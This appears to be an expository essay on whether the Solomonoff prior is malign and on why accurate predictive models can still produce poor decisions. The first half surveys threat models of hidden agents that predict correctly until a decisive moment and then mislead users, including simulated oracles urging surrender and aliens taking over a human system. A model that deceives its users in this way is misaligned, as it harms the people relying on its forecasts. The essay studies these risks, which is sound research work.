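Suppose a predictor has correctly forecast a million readings from instruments along a coast. A storm is about to strike either the eastern or the western dyke, and engineers have time to reinforce only one. The utility is +1 if they choose the right one and −1 if they choose the wrong one and the city floods. The true hypothesis μ predicts that the storm will strike in the east. A rival hypothesis made the same predictions as μ for all million readings, has ten times its weight, and predicts that the storm will strike in the west. The predictor therefore assigns μ a probability of 1/11. Reinforcing the eastern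 dyke has an expected utility of 1/11 − 10/11 = −0.82, against +0.82 for the western one, so the engineers reinforce the western dyke and the city floods.

The predictor loses ln 11, or 2.4 nats, on this forecast. The storm rules out the rival, so later forecasts are nearly perfect. Averaged over all 1,000,001 forecasts, the loss is 0.0000024 nats. If μ is 100 bits long, the bound of 69.3 nats allows at most 28 errors of this size.

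Such a rival would normally have a much lower weight than μ. If its program copies μ and adds an instruction to predict the opposite at observation 1,000,001, it has to specify that number, which takes about 20 bits for a typical number of that size. Those bits alone make its weight about a million times smaller than μ's. The malign prior argument concerns programs that need no such instruction, because someone inside them chooses when to make the wrong prediction.

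### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such programs may dominate the universal prior's predictions when important decisions depend on those predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) restated the argument and added examples. The argument has five steps, and each needs a premise.

1. **Some short programs contain agents.** A program can consist of the laws and starting state of a universe. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program can run until life evolves. The premise is that simple laws are enough to produce intelligent life.
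2. **The agents can control what their program outputs.** To serve as a hypothesis about our observations, the program must read a sequence of symbols from its universe, such as the state of one place at regular intervals. The premise is that the agents can work out their own physics, guess which places a short program would read, and control some of them.
3. **Some agents want to influence other worlds through the prior.** This is where the use of predictions for decisions enters, since the agents would have little to gain if nobody acted on the predictions. The premise is that people somewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and that the agents care about those decisions and can find out enough about them.
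4. **The agents predict correctly until it matters.** An early mistake would cost their program its weight. The premise is that they have the knowledge and computing power to reproduce our observations. Their later change of behaviour adds nothing to the program's length, because they decide on it themselves.
5. **Their program outweighs the direct hypothesis.** The premise is that a description of the agents takes fewer bits than they save by concentrating on important predictions.

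The data cannot distinguish the agents' program from the true hypothesis until the decisive moment. The two eventually predict different observations, so they are not observationally equivalent, but someone will have acted on the forecast before an observation can show which is correct.

The fifth step depends on a count of bits. Suppose the predictor observes a human typing. The direct hypothesis could simulate our universe and pick out the keyboard, which Xu expects would take a very complicated procedure. Let d be the length of this program in bits. Let 2^−s be the share of the prior's weight on sequences that someone will use, with this particular version of the prior, to make an important decision. If the agents bet only on those sequences and keep the sequences' relative weights, each sequence gets 2^s times its former weight. Let a be the number of extra bits needed to describe the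 agents, their output channel and their decision to take part. Their program then gives the data a weight of 2^−(a + d − s), compared with 2^−d for the direct hypothesis. The agents' program outweighs the direct hypothesis if s is greater than a, and a difference of 3.3 bits gives the ten-to-one odds of the dyke example.

Participants in the debate call this saving of s bits the anthropic update. The direct hypothesis needs bits to locate one sensor among everything in the universe, while the agents consider only places where somebody is using a predictor for something important. Xu compares the result to an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest description of our observations might include a description of somebody else's universe.

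Xu's estimates do not settle whether s exceeds a. He bases his estimate of a on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, an eight-by-eight starting pattern and a way of reading the output would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. For s, he guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable reference machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these give an s of 30 to 40 bits, so the agents would fall at least 88 bits short of the 128-bit guess for a.

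But these figures leave out the information needed to find a user of the prior within a universe. Xu also suggests that observations showing that somebody is making an important decision with this prior contain about a megabyte of raw information, so only programs at least that long would remain. That doesn't follow, since a short program can generate a megabyte of data. The true saving could be anywhere between his two figures. A commenter on Xu's post complains that verbal arguments make it hard to "count the number of pigeons versus the number of holes", and asks for estimates of how many short programs contain such agents and how many contain people who use the prior.

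### Can more data expose the agents?

A reviewer of Xu's post objects that, by the convergence theorem, the agents can't have lasting influence. In the long run, no computable predictor does better than the universal prior in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting predictions eventually lose their weight. The reviewer concludes that the problem must go away if users supply enough data before asking for output, but admits that nobody can compute how much is enough. In the dyke example, a million observations were not enough, because the rival agreed with the truth on all of them.

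The reviewer also notes that the theorem does not cover worlds that depend on the predictor's own output, because such worlds contain something uncomputable. On this view, the universal prior is malign only in some environments, and a general theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove the problem.

A commenter in the same discussion argued that two conditions are enough for malign behaviour. The user gets no feedback on some important decisions, and the agents can recognise those decisions. The agents can then distort only those predictions without ever being penalised. Feedback that arrives after an irreversible catastrophe is no better than none. The reviewer accepted much of this and suggested that users need to know the right answers for every class of decisions the agents could recognise, so that they can train the system on examples. The commenter added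 that users must also find the relevant cases in advance, since otherwise a system could fail catastrophically the first time it encounters one.

### Can the agents control the output?

The second step faces a difficulty, which Xu also discusses, because a short program would most naturally start reading its universe at the beginning, long before any agents exist. Christiano answers that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, since a camera on Earth also starts recording late and in an obscure place. The comparison depends only on how many more bits one hypothesis needs than the other to specify when and where to start reading.

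In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano defends this step against a critic who argues that the agents cannot know what their program outputs, because nothing in their world reveals the output rule. The critic imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could mean "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". The agents would then face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence would not help because they would have no evidence about which is correct.

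Christiano replies that the agents can ignore output rules that nobody could exploit and prepare for many others at once, so they do not have to guess the one correct rule. They could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, produce events of unprecedented energy or build a quadrillion cameras. He is confident that the share of output rules that read such signals is far larger than the share that happen to read one particular camera on Earth, though he concedes that the agents live later in history than the camera and in a busier universe. This seems to be the right comparison, but his confidence rests on intuition, as no one in the exchange calculates either share.

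The agents may also not want to use resources on this. Christiano points out that a civilisation can limit its effort by taking part with only 1% probability, which penalises its hypothesis by less than 7 bits. The critic finds it odd for rational agents to toss a coin and then act as if only one of their goals mattered. Christiano answers that randomising is only one of their available strategies, so agents who want influence will do at least as well as that.

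Xu doubts that the efforts of many civilisations would cancel out. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilisation may have most of the influence over any one decision. A hundred equally influential civilisations could also share influence, with each acting 1% of the time.

### Agents who cannot compute the prior

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, and agents inside a program can only do what a program can do, so they cannot calculate the prior's predictions or simulate anyone who does.

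If the people making the decisions somehow have the exact prior, the agents would have influence over it but could not simulate those people's world, because that world is not computable. If the people use a computable approximation, the agents may be able to simulate them, but it's unclear whether the agents have any influence over the approximation. A program that runs a universe until life evolves, and whose inhabitants then simulate other universes, is extremely slow. Anyone who designs a predictor for practical use has to stop slow programs or give them little weight, so the agents would have little or no influence over its predictions.

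Defenders reply that understanding a procedure well enough to exploit it is easier than carrying it out. An expert advising a government can guess which signals of competence the officials trust without simulating the whole government. Similarly, the agents could reason about which kinds of worlds use something like the universal prior, and for what. Nostalgebraist doubts that we can treat the agents' approximation as exact, because the people they simulate also use an approximation, which may contain agents with a cruder one, and so on. Small errors at each level might add up to a completely different result.

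Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives a further reason for doubt, which is that computable approximations to the universal prior do not always converge. To manipulate somebody's predictions, the agents would therefore need to know which approximation that person uses, not just that it approximates the universal prior. This doesn't refute Christiano's claim about the exact prior, but the claim doesn't automatically apply to a predictor somebody builds, because the agents' weight in that predictor depends on how its designers made it computable.

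### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and that it would be wrong to call this an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he no longer finds this answer sufficient.

He calls the decision maker's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it and runs on some physical machine, but the universal prior does not include this knowledge. Under the prior, the observations might as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a predictor. Adversaria's inhabitants only care about decision makers,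 so their hypothesis includes most of this information without extra bits, which gives the manipulators an advantage.

Wyeth also quotes a reply in which Wei Dai compares the two hypotheses term by term. If both worlds have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, each hypothesis has to specify the laws, one set of starting conditions and a pointer to one place. The simulation technology adds nothing to the description because it develops by itself. If Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the original, their combined weight can make up for a disadvantage of 40 bits.

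Wyeth still has many reservations. For the argument to work, Adversaria must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whose behaviour they can't compute. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria.

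He also expects the influence to fade. If the manipulators intervene only right after moments that are easy to describe, they will have fewer and fewer opportunities, because there are only about two million descriptions of up to 20 bits. As such moments pass without intervention, Predictoria should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. This may take many years, however, and Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could keep their weight by restarting their simulations from a Predictoria that has seen no intervention. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, and he is unsure whether the question is at all relevant to alignment.

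### A problem about simulations

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) makes the case without relying on program lengths. Humans must either go to war with an alien civilisation or accept its demands, and they ask an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years from now. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that for every real decision like this, there could be millions of easily run simulations of an oracle facing it. The most likely reason for running them is to influence real oracles, and the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. These simulators would show the oracle a satisfied president if it recommends surrender, so the oracle recommends surrender.

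Matolcsi sees two mistakes in this way of using an oracle. The first is to overlook that the humans and the oracle may have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. A simulator would have reason to simulate an oracle at such a moment but little reason to simulate a poor farmer in a border region, so the farmer has good reason to doubt the oracle's theory. The second and more important mistake, in his view, is to ask for a probability when the decision depends on expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one controls a billion times as many resources as each simulated one. The oracle gives the real case a probability of about one in a million, yet that case accounts for 99.9% of the resources at stake. Someone who weighs outcomes by importance should therefore act almost as if the decision were real.

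This explains how a predictor can be correct by its own prior and still be a bad adviser. Matolcsi invokes the universal prior when there are infinitely many copies of each situation and comparing them requires weights. A single simulation can then outweigh reality if its description is short enough. His argument shows that Christiano's worry doesn't depend on Turing machines or a peculiar measure of length. But his argument requires an oracle that reasons about simulations in this way, whereas Christiano's is meant to follow from the definition of the prior.

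Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, takes a similar view in her review of Xu's post. Xu calls the universal prior "very strange" and its notion of simplicity unintuitive, and hopes that another notion might help. Kosoy disagrees that the notion of simplicity is at fault. She expects the problem in any agent that prefers simple explanations, is intelligent enough to work out which civilisations are likely to exist elsewhere, and describes the world only through its own actions and observations, a property she calls Cartesianism. A Cartesian hypothesis needs "bridge rules", which specify how the laws of a world produce one particular observer's observations. Malign hypotheses need fewer bits for these rules because the simulators have made that observer the centre of their simulation.

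Kosoy's example is a being that wizards have summoned to save their world. It learns the laws of that world easily, but wonders why it is the one summoned and not a milkmaid. Its best explanation is that simulators would focus on somebody like it, so it decides to serve them. In the discussion, another participant replies that people are never so confident in abstract arguments, and that no such argument would make him stab his family. Kosoy thinks people doubt these arguments because they don't know the subject, and that they might change their minds if theories about simulators were the only ones that explained the exact values of physical constants.

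Several people accept the argument but consider it a minor issue. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an online index of the debate, lists a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu himself says the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. A commenter on his post adds that the problem arises only for people much less capable than the agents inside their own prior, a situation they should avoid anyway. These are good reasons not to worry about malign priors in present predictors. They are weaker against Kosoy's argument, because she expects the danger to appear once a system can reason about such civilisations, whatever prior it began with.

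### Penalising running time

The universal prior does not penalise programs for running a long time, and malign programs depend on this, so one proposed fix is a speed prior. Schmidhuber's version, described earlier, divides a program's weight by the number of steps it takes. Xu expects this to reduce the weight of the agents' programs, because the agents first have to evolve, take control of their universe, understand its physics and simulate other worlds.

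How much dividing by running time helps depends on which hypothesis the agents are competing with. Suppose their program takes 10⁶⁰ steps, while a local model that simulates only the person at the keyboard takes 10¹⁵. The division lowers the agents' weight by 199 bits and the local model's by 50, so the local model gains about 150 bits on them. But if the local model takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the agents' program, counting the bits the agents save, the agents are still ahead by about 850 bits. A direct hypothesis that simulates our whole universe may be as slow as the agents' program, in which case it gains nothing on them.

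The agents' program might also be faster than it seems. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a hypothesis could reason abstractly about whether we live among aliens who will intervene, without simulating the aliens in detail. Such reasoning can be both short and quick. A commenter reasonably asks how the program could work out what the aliens want without simulating them. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs can be malign. A program may reach its answer quickly by searching for another procedure and running it, and the search may favour procedures that are slower than necessary.

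Another option, proposed by a commenter on Wyeth's post, is to give equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and exclude those that run longer than a certain time. The usual error bound then holds relative to every program within these limits. Another commenter objects that the limits would probably exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it is so inefficient. The best remaining program might then be an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. The bound would allow this for the same reason it allowed the error about the dykes.

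### Conditioning on the decision

The agents' main advantage is that they consider only important predictions made with a particular prior. Conditioning the prior on the fact that somebody is using it for an important decision would give the direct hypothesis the same advantage. In the earlier notation, both hypotheses would then save *s* bits, but the agents' hypothesis would still need an extra *a* bits.

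*Some problems with making induction benign* examines this proposal with a predictor that people use to forecast what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Suppose the predictor starts from the fact that it is a physical device in some universe, and works out which device it might be. Alien civilisations could build many copies of it, feed them the same data, and follow the data with a message that would let the aliens take over the human system. Most devices that had received these data would then be alien-built copies, so the predictor would forecast the aliens' message. Checking whether the humans are real would not solve this, because the aliens could set aside actual planets as "zoos" and use nanobots to influence what the person in the room writes.

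The next idea is to weight each device by how much of the universe its predictions affect, as Matolcsi's point about expected value would suggest. An Earth in a zoo has little influence, so it would get little weight. But the designers would have to specify which parts of the universe are important before the system had learned anything about it. If they made a mistake, aliens could exploit it by giving their zoos control over something worthless that the measure counted as important. The post is pessimistic about getting such a measure right, and reports that Christiano was too.

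A commenter points out that an agent with the correct utility function would weigh importance by itself, but if it has to learn that function by predicting human behaviour, malign hypotheses can corrupt what it learns. The commenter therefore argues that designers first have to bring the weight of the true hypothesis close to that of the malign ones, for example by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with little added complexity. Only then can the agent protect itself by acting cautiously where the hypotheses disagree.

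Any rule that makes a system stop and ask when it is unsure depends on the first part, because a system that gives malign hypotheses 99.9999999% of the weight isn't unsure and so won't ask. One participant in the discussion under Xu's post calculates that the true hypothesis must be within 30 bits of the malign ones for confidence thresholds to work at that level. Kosoy expects that removing bridge rules from the hypotheses would take away most of the malign ones' advantage, though it would not eliminate them.

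Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, or making it depend on very precise historical data. Agents who cannot predict which machine we will use cannot concentrate on its users. He estimates that this would reduce their savings by 20 to 30 bits. The approach fails if some universes can simulate our history precisely enough, or if the agents coordinate to divide the possible machines among themselves.

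### Trained networks

The malign prior argument is theoretical. The people debating it report no experiment in which agents inside one of a predictor's hypotheses took control of the predictor, and their figures for program lengths are guesses. They also disagree about whether the argument applies to neural networks. According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks and thinks they are likely to generalise catastrophically. Kosoy expects her version to cover neural networks if they are powerful enough. Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to any approximation of the universal prior that could run in our universe. A commenter under his post expects that early superintelligent systems will rely on rules of thumb, as people do, and so won't be vulnerable.

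*Some problems with making induction benign* claims that the original problem returns for convolutional networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. These networks use the same parameters at many positions in their input, so a few parameters can specify a long computation. It also reports a remark by Christiano that networks that do not share parameters are probably safe, because training has to set separate parameters for each step of the computation. Simulating a universe that took 10⁶⁰ steps to produce its agents would then require at least 10⁶⁰ parameters.

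## Predictive accuracy and decision quality when the true hypothesis is missing

In practice, AI systems do not use a universal prior. Most use a neural network of fixed size, so their hypothesis class is the set of functions the network can represent. The architecture and training procedure act as an implicit prior over these functions, because they make some easier to learn than others. The true environment is almost never in the class. The regret bound for mixtures still holds and guarantees a log loss close to that of the best member, but the member with the lowest log loss does not necessarily lead to the best decisions.

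### Room for one connection

Starting the machine has a utility of +1 if it holds and −500 if it breaks, and leaving it off has a utility of 0. It would break if started on 1% of days, and on those days it always rattles in the morning. A lamp on its casing turns red or green with equal probability, and a dial shows in the morning which colour it will be. Each evening, the system finds out the lamp's colour and whether the machine would have broken if started. It has the capacity to learn only one connection, either between the rattle and breaking or between the dial and the lamp's colour. For the other, it learns only how often each outcome occurs.

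| What the model tracks | Log loss on the lamp | Log loss on the break | Total per day | Utility per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dial | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| The rattle | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.99 |

The dial model predicts the lamp perfectly, but every day it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the machine breaking if started. At that probability, starting the machine has an expected utility of −4.01, so a system that uses the dial model always leaves the machine off. The rattle model predicts the lamp no better than chance, but a system that uses it starts the machine on the 99% of days without a rattle and never breaks it.

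Training by log loss selects the dial model, and a Bayesian system that starts with equal weights on both models also comes to favour it. The expected difference in log loss is 0.637 nats per day, or 14 nats after 22 days, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favour of the dial model. More data increase these odds further, even though the dial model is useless to the system.

Learning a connection lowers log loss by the amount of uncertainty the connection removes, and the lamp is as uncertain as anything with two outcomes can be. Both losses would stay the same if a break cost five million instead of 500, because log loss doesn't depend on the stakes. To reverse the ranking, the trainers would have to weight a nat lost on the break more than 12.4 times as heavily as a nat lost on the lamp. A larger network could learn both connections, but real environments contain many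 variables like the lamp, and log loss falls most when the extra capacity goes to whichever connections remove the most uncertainty.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts how its environment responds to actions, then plans with that model. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed next states, which is equivalent to minimising log loss. This objective does not depend on the reward that the planner maximises.

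Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for a task in which a moving cart balances a pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. The more accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole range of possible situations. They then altered a cart model that earned a reward of 176, searching for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that lowered the reward but not the likelihood. The altered model earned 98, with a slightly higher likelihood than before, and its plans looked much like the original ones except at a single moment. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result shows that an accurate model can be bad for planning, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

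In a more recent experiment, reported in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated drone plan its flight with four different predictors, none of them deliberately degraded. The median error in the drone's predicted position one second ahead ranged from 2.6 to 32.8 centimetres, but the drone reached its goal in 68 or 69 of 100 scenes with every predictor. A test of this size can miss modest differences. The drone also failed in different ways. With the least accurate predictor it crashed 13 times and ran out of time 19 times, while with one of the learned predictors it crashed 21 times and ran out of time 10 times. Which predictor is best therefore depends on how much worse a crash is than running out of time, which prediction error does not measure.

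Min and colleagues also gave one of the learned models slightly wrong figures for the drone's mass and thrust. Successes fell from 69 to 18 when the figures were wrong in one direction and to 8 when they were wrong in the other. The direction with 8 successes had the smaller median prediction error, and only its largest prediction errors were worse than the other direction's.

Planning also makes a model's errors matter more than their average size suggests. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as model exploitation, where a planner's search leads it to situations whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about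 0 across all the plans, but the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 3.2. The planner will choose a disastrous plan if the model overrates it enough.

### Training a model for its use

As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors near an expert's path and less to errors far from it, to focus the model's limited capacity on situations that mattered for the task. This improved performance on the cart task when there was little training data. But the method requires knowing the best path in advance, and an agent that already has that path hardly needs a model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey later remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that most algorithms still train the model for accuracy alone.

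Other remedies use the agent's values directly. Planning algorithms usually evaluate a policy by repeating an operation called a Bellman update. It takes a provisional value v for every state and replaces the value of each state s by

expected value of [r + γ · v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Repeating this for a fixed policy leads to the policy's true values, whatever values it started from. The model's predictions enter only through the expected reward and the expected value of v(s′). Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore trains the model to make its updates match those of the real environment. (The exact version, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes it, compares updates that assume the best action in each state.)

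*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalised this idea. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. For example, suppose a machine can end the day cool, warm or broken, with values of 1, 1 and −500 and true probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. A model with probabilities of 0.99, 0 and 0.01 yields the same expected value, −4.01. It predicts badly, since its log loss becomes infinite on the first warm day, but a planner with these values will make the same choice with either model.

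Grimm and colleagues prove that when a limited class of models contains a value-equivalent one, maximum likelihood may still select a different model. In the dial and rattle example, the rattle model gives the exact value of starting or not starting the machine, but it has the higher log loss, so maximum likelihood rejects it. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and video games. MuZero plans with a learned model that is never trained to reproduce what the board or screen will look like.

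An older remedy than all of these also addresses untried actions. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed choosing the model by its likelihood plus an optimistic bonus for the reward that the best policy would earn if the model were true. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) applies the idea to pretrained models that continue to learn during use, in simulated tasks where the images or the physics have changed since training. Continuing to train for accuracy raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over a frozen model, and adding the optimistic bonus raised it by 13.5 points. In one navigation task, however, both kinds of training made the agent worse.

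### Perfect accuracy on the wrong sample

In the lamp example, the better predictor plainly does not account for the hazard. An agent can also lose to an opponent with a correct model even when its own model has passed a demanding test without errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026 preprint) studies code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to simulate a game after reading its rules. Each program is checked against the real game and passes only if it correctly predicts every transition in a sample of randomly played games. A search algorithm then uses the program to plan moves.

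The main experiment uses a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 combined moves. This rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose their general early. Good players survive much longer, and Aguilar Martín says the rule decides about half of their games. That seems too high, because two separate counts in the preprint found that only 43% and 27.5% of such games reached the limit.

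To isolate the effect, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a stand-in that simulates the game correctly except that it omits the added rule. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 0.404 against an opponent with the correct rules. When both players had the correct rules, the score was 0.495, slightly under one half by chance or because of small asymmetries. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the difference of 0.091 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117.

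Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 of them, and nine passed the check with 100% accuracy, each because its sample happened to contain no game that the missing rule decided. These nine scored 0.345, compared with 0.499 for a fair match on the same random seeds. The larger loss probably reflects other small mistakes in the programs. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

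Aguilar Martín summarises the risk in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N.

The play cost is the loss in score when the model lacks the rule, rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the check. The second factor is the probability that none of the N games triggers the rule. It is exact if the games are independent. The table uses a check of 40 games and a play cost of 0.091. Its rarities come from the same game with different move limits.

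| Rarity | Probability that 40 games miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.056 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 0.025 | 0.358 | 0.033 |
| 0.007 | 0.765 | 0.070 |

If random play triggers a rule in 2.5% of games, it takes 117 games to catch the rule with 95% probability. If random play triggers it in one game out of 1,000, it takes about 3,000. The formula assumes that missing a rule reduces performance by the same amount whether the rule is common or rare, which was roughly true in this game but may not be in others. An accompanying, more general theorem shows that the loss in performance can't exceed the probability that the planner ever queries its model about a situation where the model is wrong. Until it does, a game with the faulty model and a game with the correct one proceed identically, provided all random choices are the same. A check should therefore sample the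 situations that the planner evaluates, including those that arise only during its search.

The formula also leaves out the cases where the sample contains the rule but the language model doesn't learn it. Aguilar Martín found this to be common. In 120 attempts with two sizes of GPT-5.4, with at least 40 games each, no program included the missing rule. In 12 further attempts, the feedback stated the correct result next to the program's wrong one, but the models still never added the rule. One sentence in the instructions fixed the problem. The written rules worked like a prior that the examples could not overcome. Only a few trials used models from other companies, so this may not hold for stronger systems.

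A second game, Beacon, makes the gap between predictive accuracy and decision quality as wide as possible. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves in a row to stay in the game. The type determines which move is safe, so an observer can infer it from the moves. In the last round, each player guesses the other's type. Aguilar Martín hand-built a faulty model that infers the type correctly until the last round and then reverses it. A random game has a 1 in 65,536 chance of reaching that round, and a check of 8,156 comparisons across 2,000 random games found no mismatch. The faulty model then lost all 1,200 of its games, whereas two correct models always draw. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the fault.

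Aguilar Martín designed both games to produce this failure, and the preprint shows that this was difficult. Four small games with complete rules showed either no gap or an unimportant one, and in tic-tac-toe a comparison over all 5,478 reachable positions confirmed that the program was correct. Of the six extra rules tried first, those that gave a planner a strong advantage also came into play in at least 12% of random games. The failure requires something very important that competent play leads to but random play almost never reaches. Chess-like games rarely have this structure. It is more common where people and machines try hard to avoid disasters, because the records then contain few of them.

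### Accuracy and planning in latent world models

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, preprint, October 2026) examines latent world models, which encode each observation as a list of numbers and predict the next list instead of the next image. The training loss has no physical meaning because each model learns its own encoding. Cheung and He therefore trained a separate decoder to read physical quantities, such as the position of a block, from the encodings of real observations, then froze it and applied it to the predicted encodings.

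They took a published model with 15 million parameters, trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) and measured its prediction error and planning success after each. They repeated this with three random seeds. In PushT, a task that involves pushing a block to a target position, the averages were:

| Epoch | Reduction in prediction error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
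| 1 | 32.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 37.9% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 94.7% |

Accuracy and planning improved together in the first epoch. Across the 15 models from epochs 1 to 5, prediction error and planning success were almost uncorrelated (−0.010). Including the starting model makes the correlation −0.88, but that figure depends almost entirely on the change during the first epoch.

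Cheung and He's figures do not establish their conclusion that the relationship between prediction error and success saturates. In the first epoch, success rose by 4.4 points as error fell by 32%. At the same rate, the remaining 7.7% reduction would have added about 1.1 points. That would have been too small to detect, since they estimate that one evaluation can't resolve differences below 4 to 7 points. Even if the 15 models were independent, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the models come from only three training runs.

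The results rule out the simpler explanation that the task had become too easy for success to rise further. When the block started in an area with little training data, success began at 80%, so there was room for improvement. It rose to 89% after the first epoch and was 87.5% after the fifth.

The results for another task are harder to explain by noise. In TwoRoom, where the agent has to find its way through a doorway, five more epochs of training cut the prediction error by 93%. Planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1), even though the original model succeeded only 82% to 88% of the time and so had room to improve. The large gain in accuracy therefore improved planning success by at most a few points, at least for this model and planner. In a third task, the original model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% depending only on the random seed of the evaluation,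 so a comparison based on a single run would be unreliable.

### The case for accuracy

In some of these experiments, better predictions did accompany better decisions. The first epoch improved both measures in PushT, and Lambert and colleagues found a positive trend on expert data. Cheung and He found that their original model predicted and planned worse where training data were scarce, with planning success 18 points lower. The inequality for expected utility also guarantees that a sufficiently accurate model supports nearly optimal choices for any bounded utility function of what it predicts. The experiments concern errors that are too large, or in the wrong places, for this guarantee to help.

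The main argument for accuracy is that a system's goals may change, and a model trained for one utility function may have discarded information needed for the next. The rattle model is perfect for deciding whether to start the machine, but someone who wins 1 for guessing the colour of the lamp correctly would average 0.5 a day with it and 1 with the dial model. The model that never predicts a warm machine is useless to anyone who cares whether the machine is warm.

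Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly the set of adequate models shrinks as a model has to work for more policies and value functions. In an environment with 10 states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. If a model must give correct updates for two independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 100 of these numbers remain free. (Policies or functions are independent if none is a weighted combination of the others.) With ten value functions, none remain free, so only the true model is adequate. A system that must serve every possible goal in such an environment therefore needs perfect predictions.

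The same theorem implies that if a limited hypothesis class does not contain the true model, no member of the class is adequate for all policies and all value functions. Somebody therefore has to decide which goals the model should serve, because training by log loss favours whatever is most uncertain by default. Yu and colleagues infer that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a stated set of policies and values, and they ask researchers who present a model as a basis for decisions to specify which decisions. They find that for many current video models, the only evidence for claims about planning is that the images are realistic.

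### Forecasts for every decision-maker at once

A forecaster can serve many decision-makers without predicting perfectly if it is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability p happen in a share p of cases. Across all the cases where it announced p, the average utility of any action equals the expected utility calculated from p, so the action with the highest expected utility was the best single action for those cases. This holds for every utility function that depends only on the action and the event. Anyone with such a utility function who acts on the forecasts therefore does at least as well as they would have done with any fixed action.

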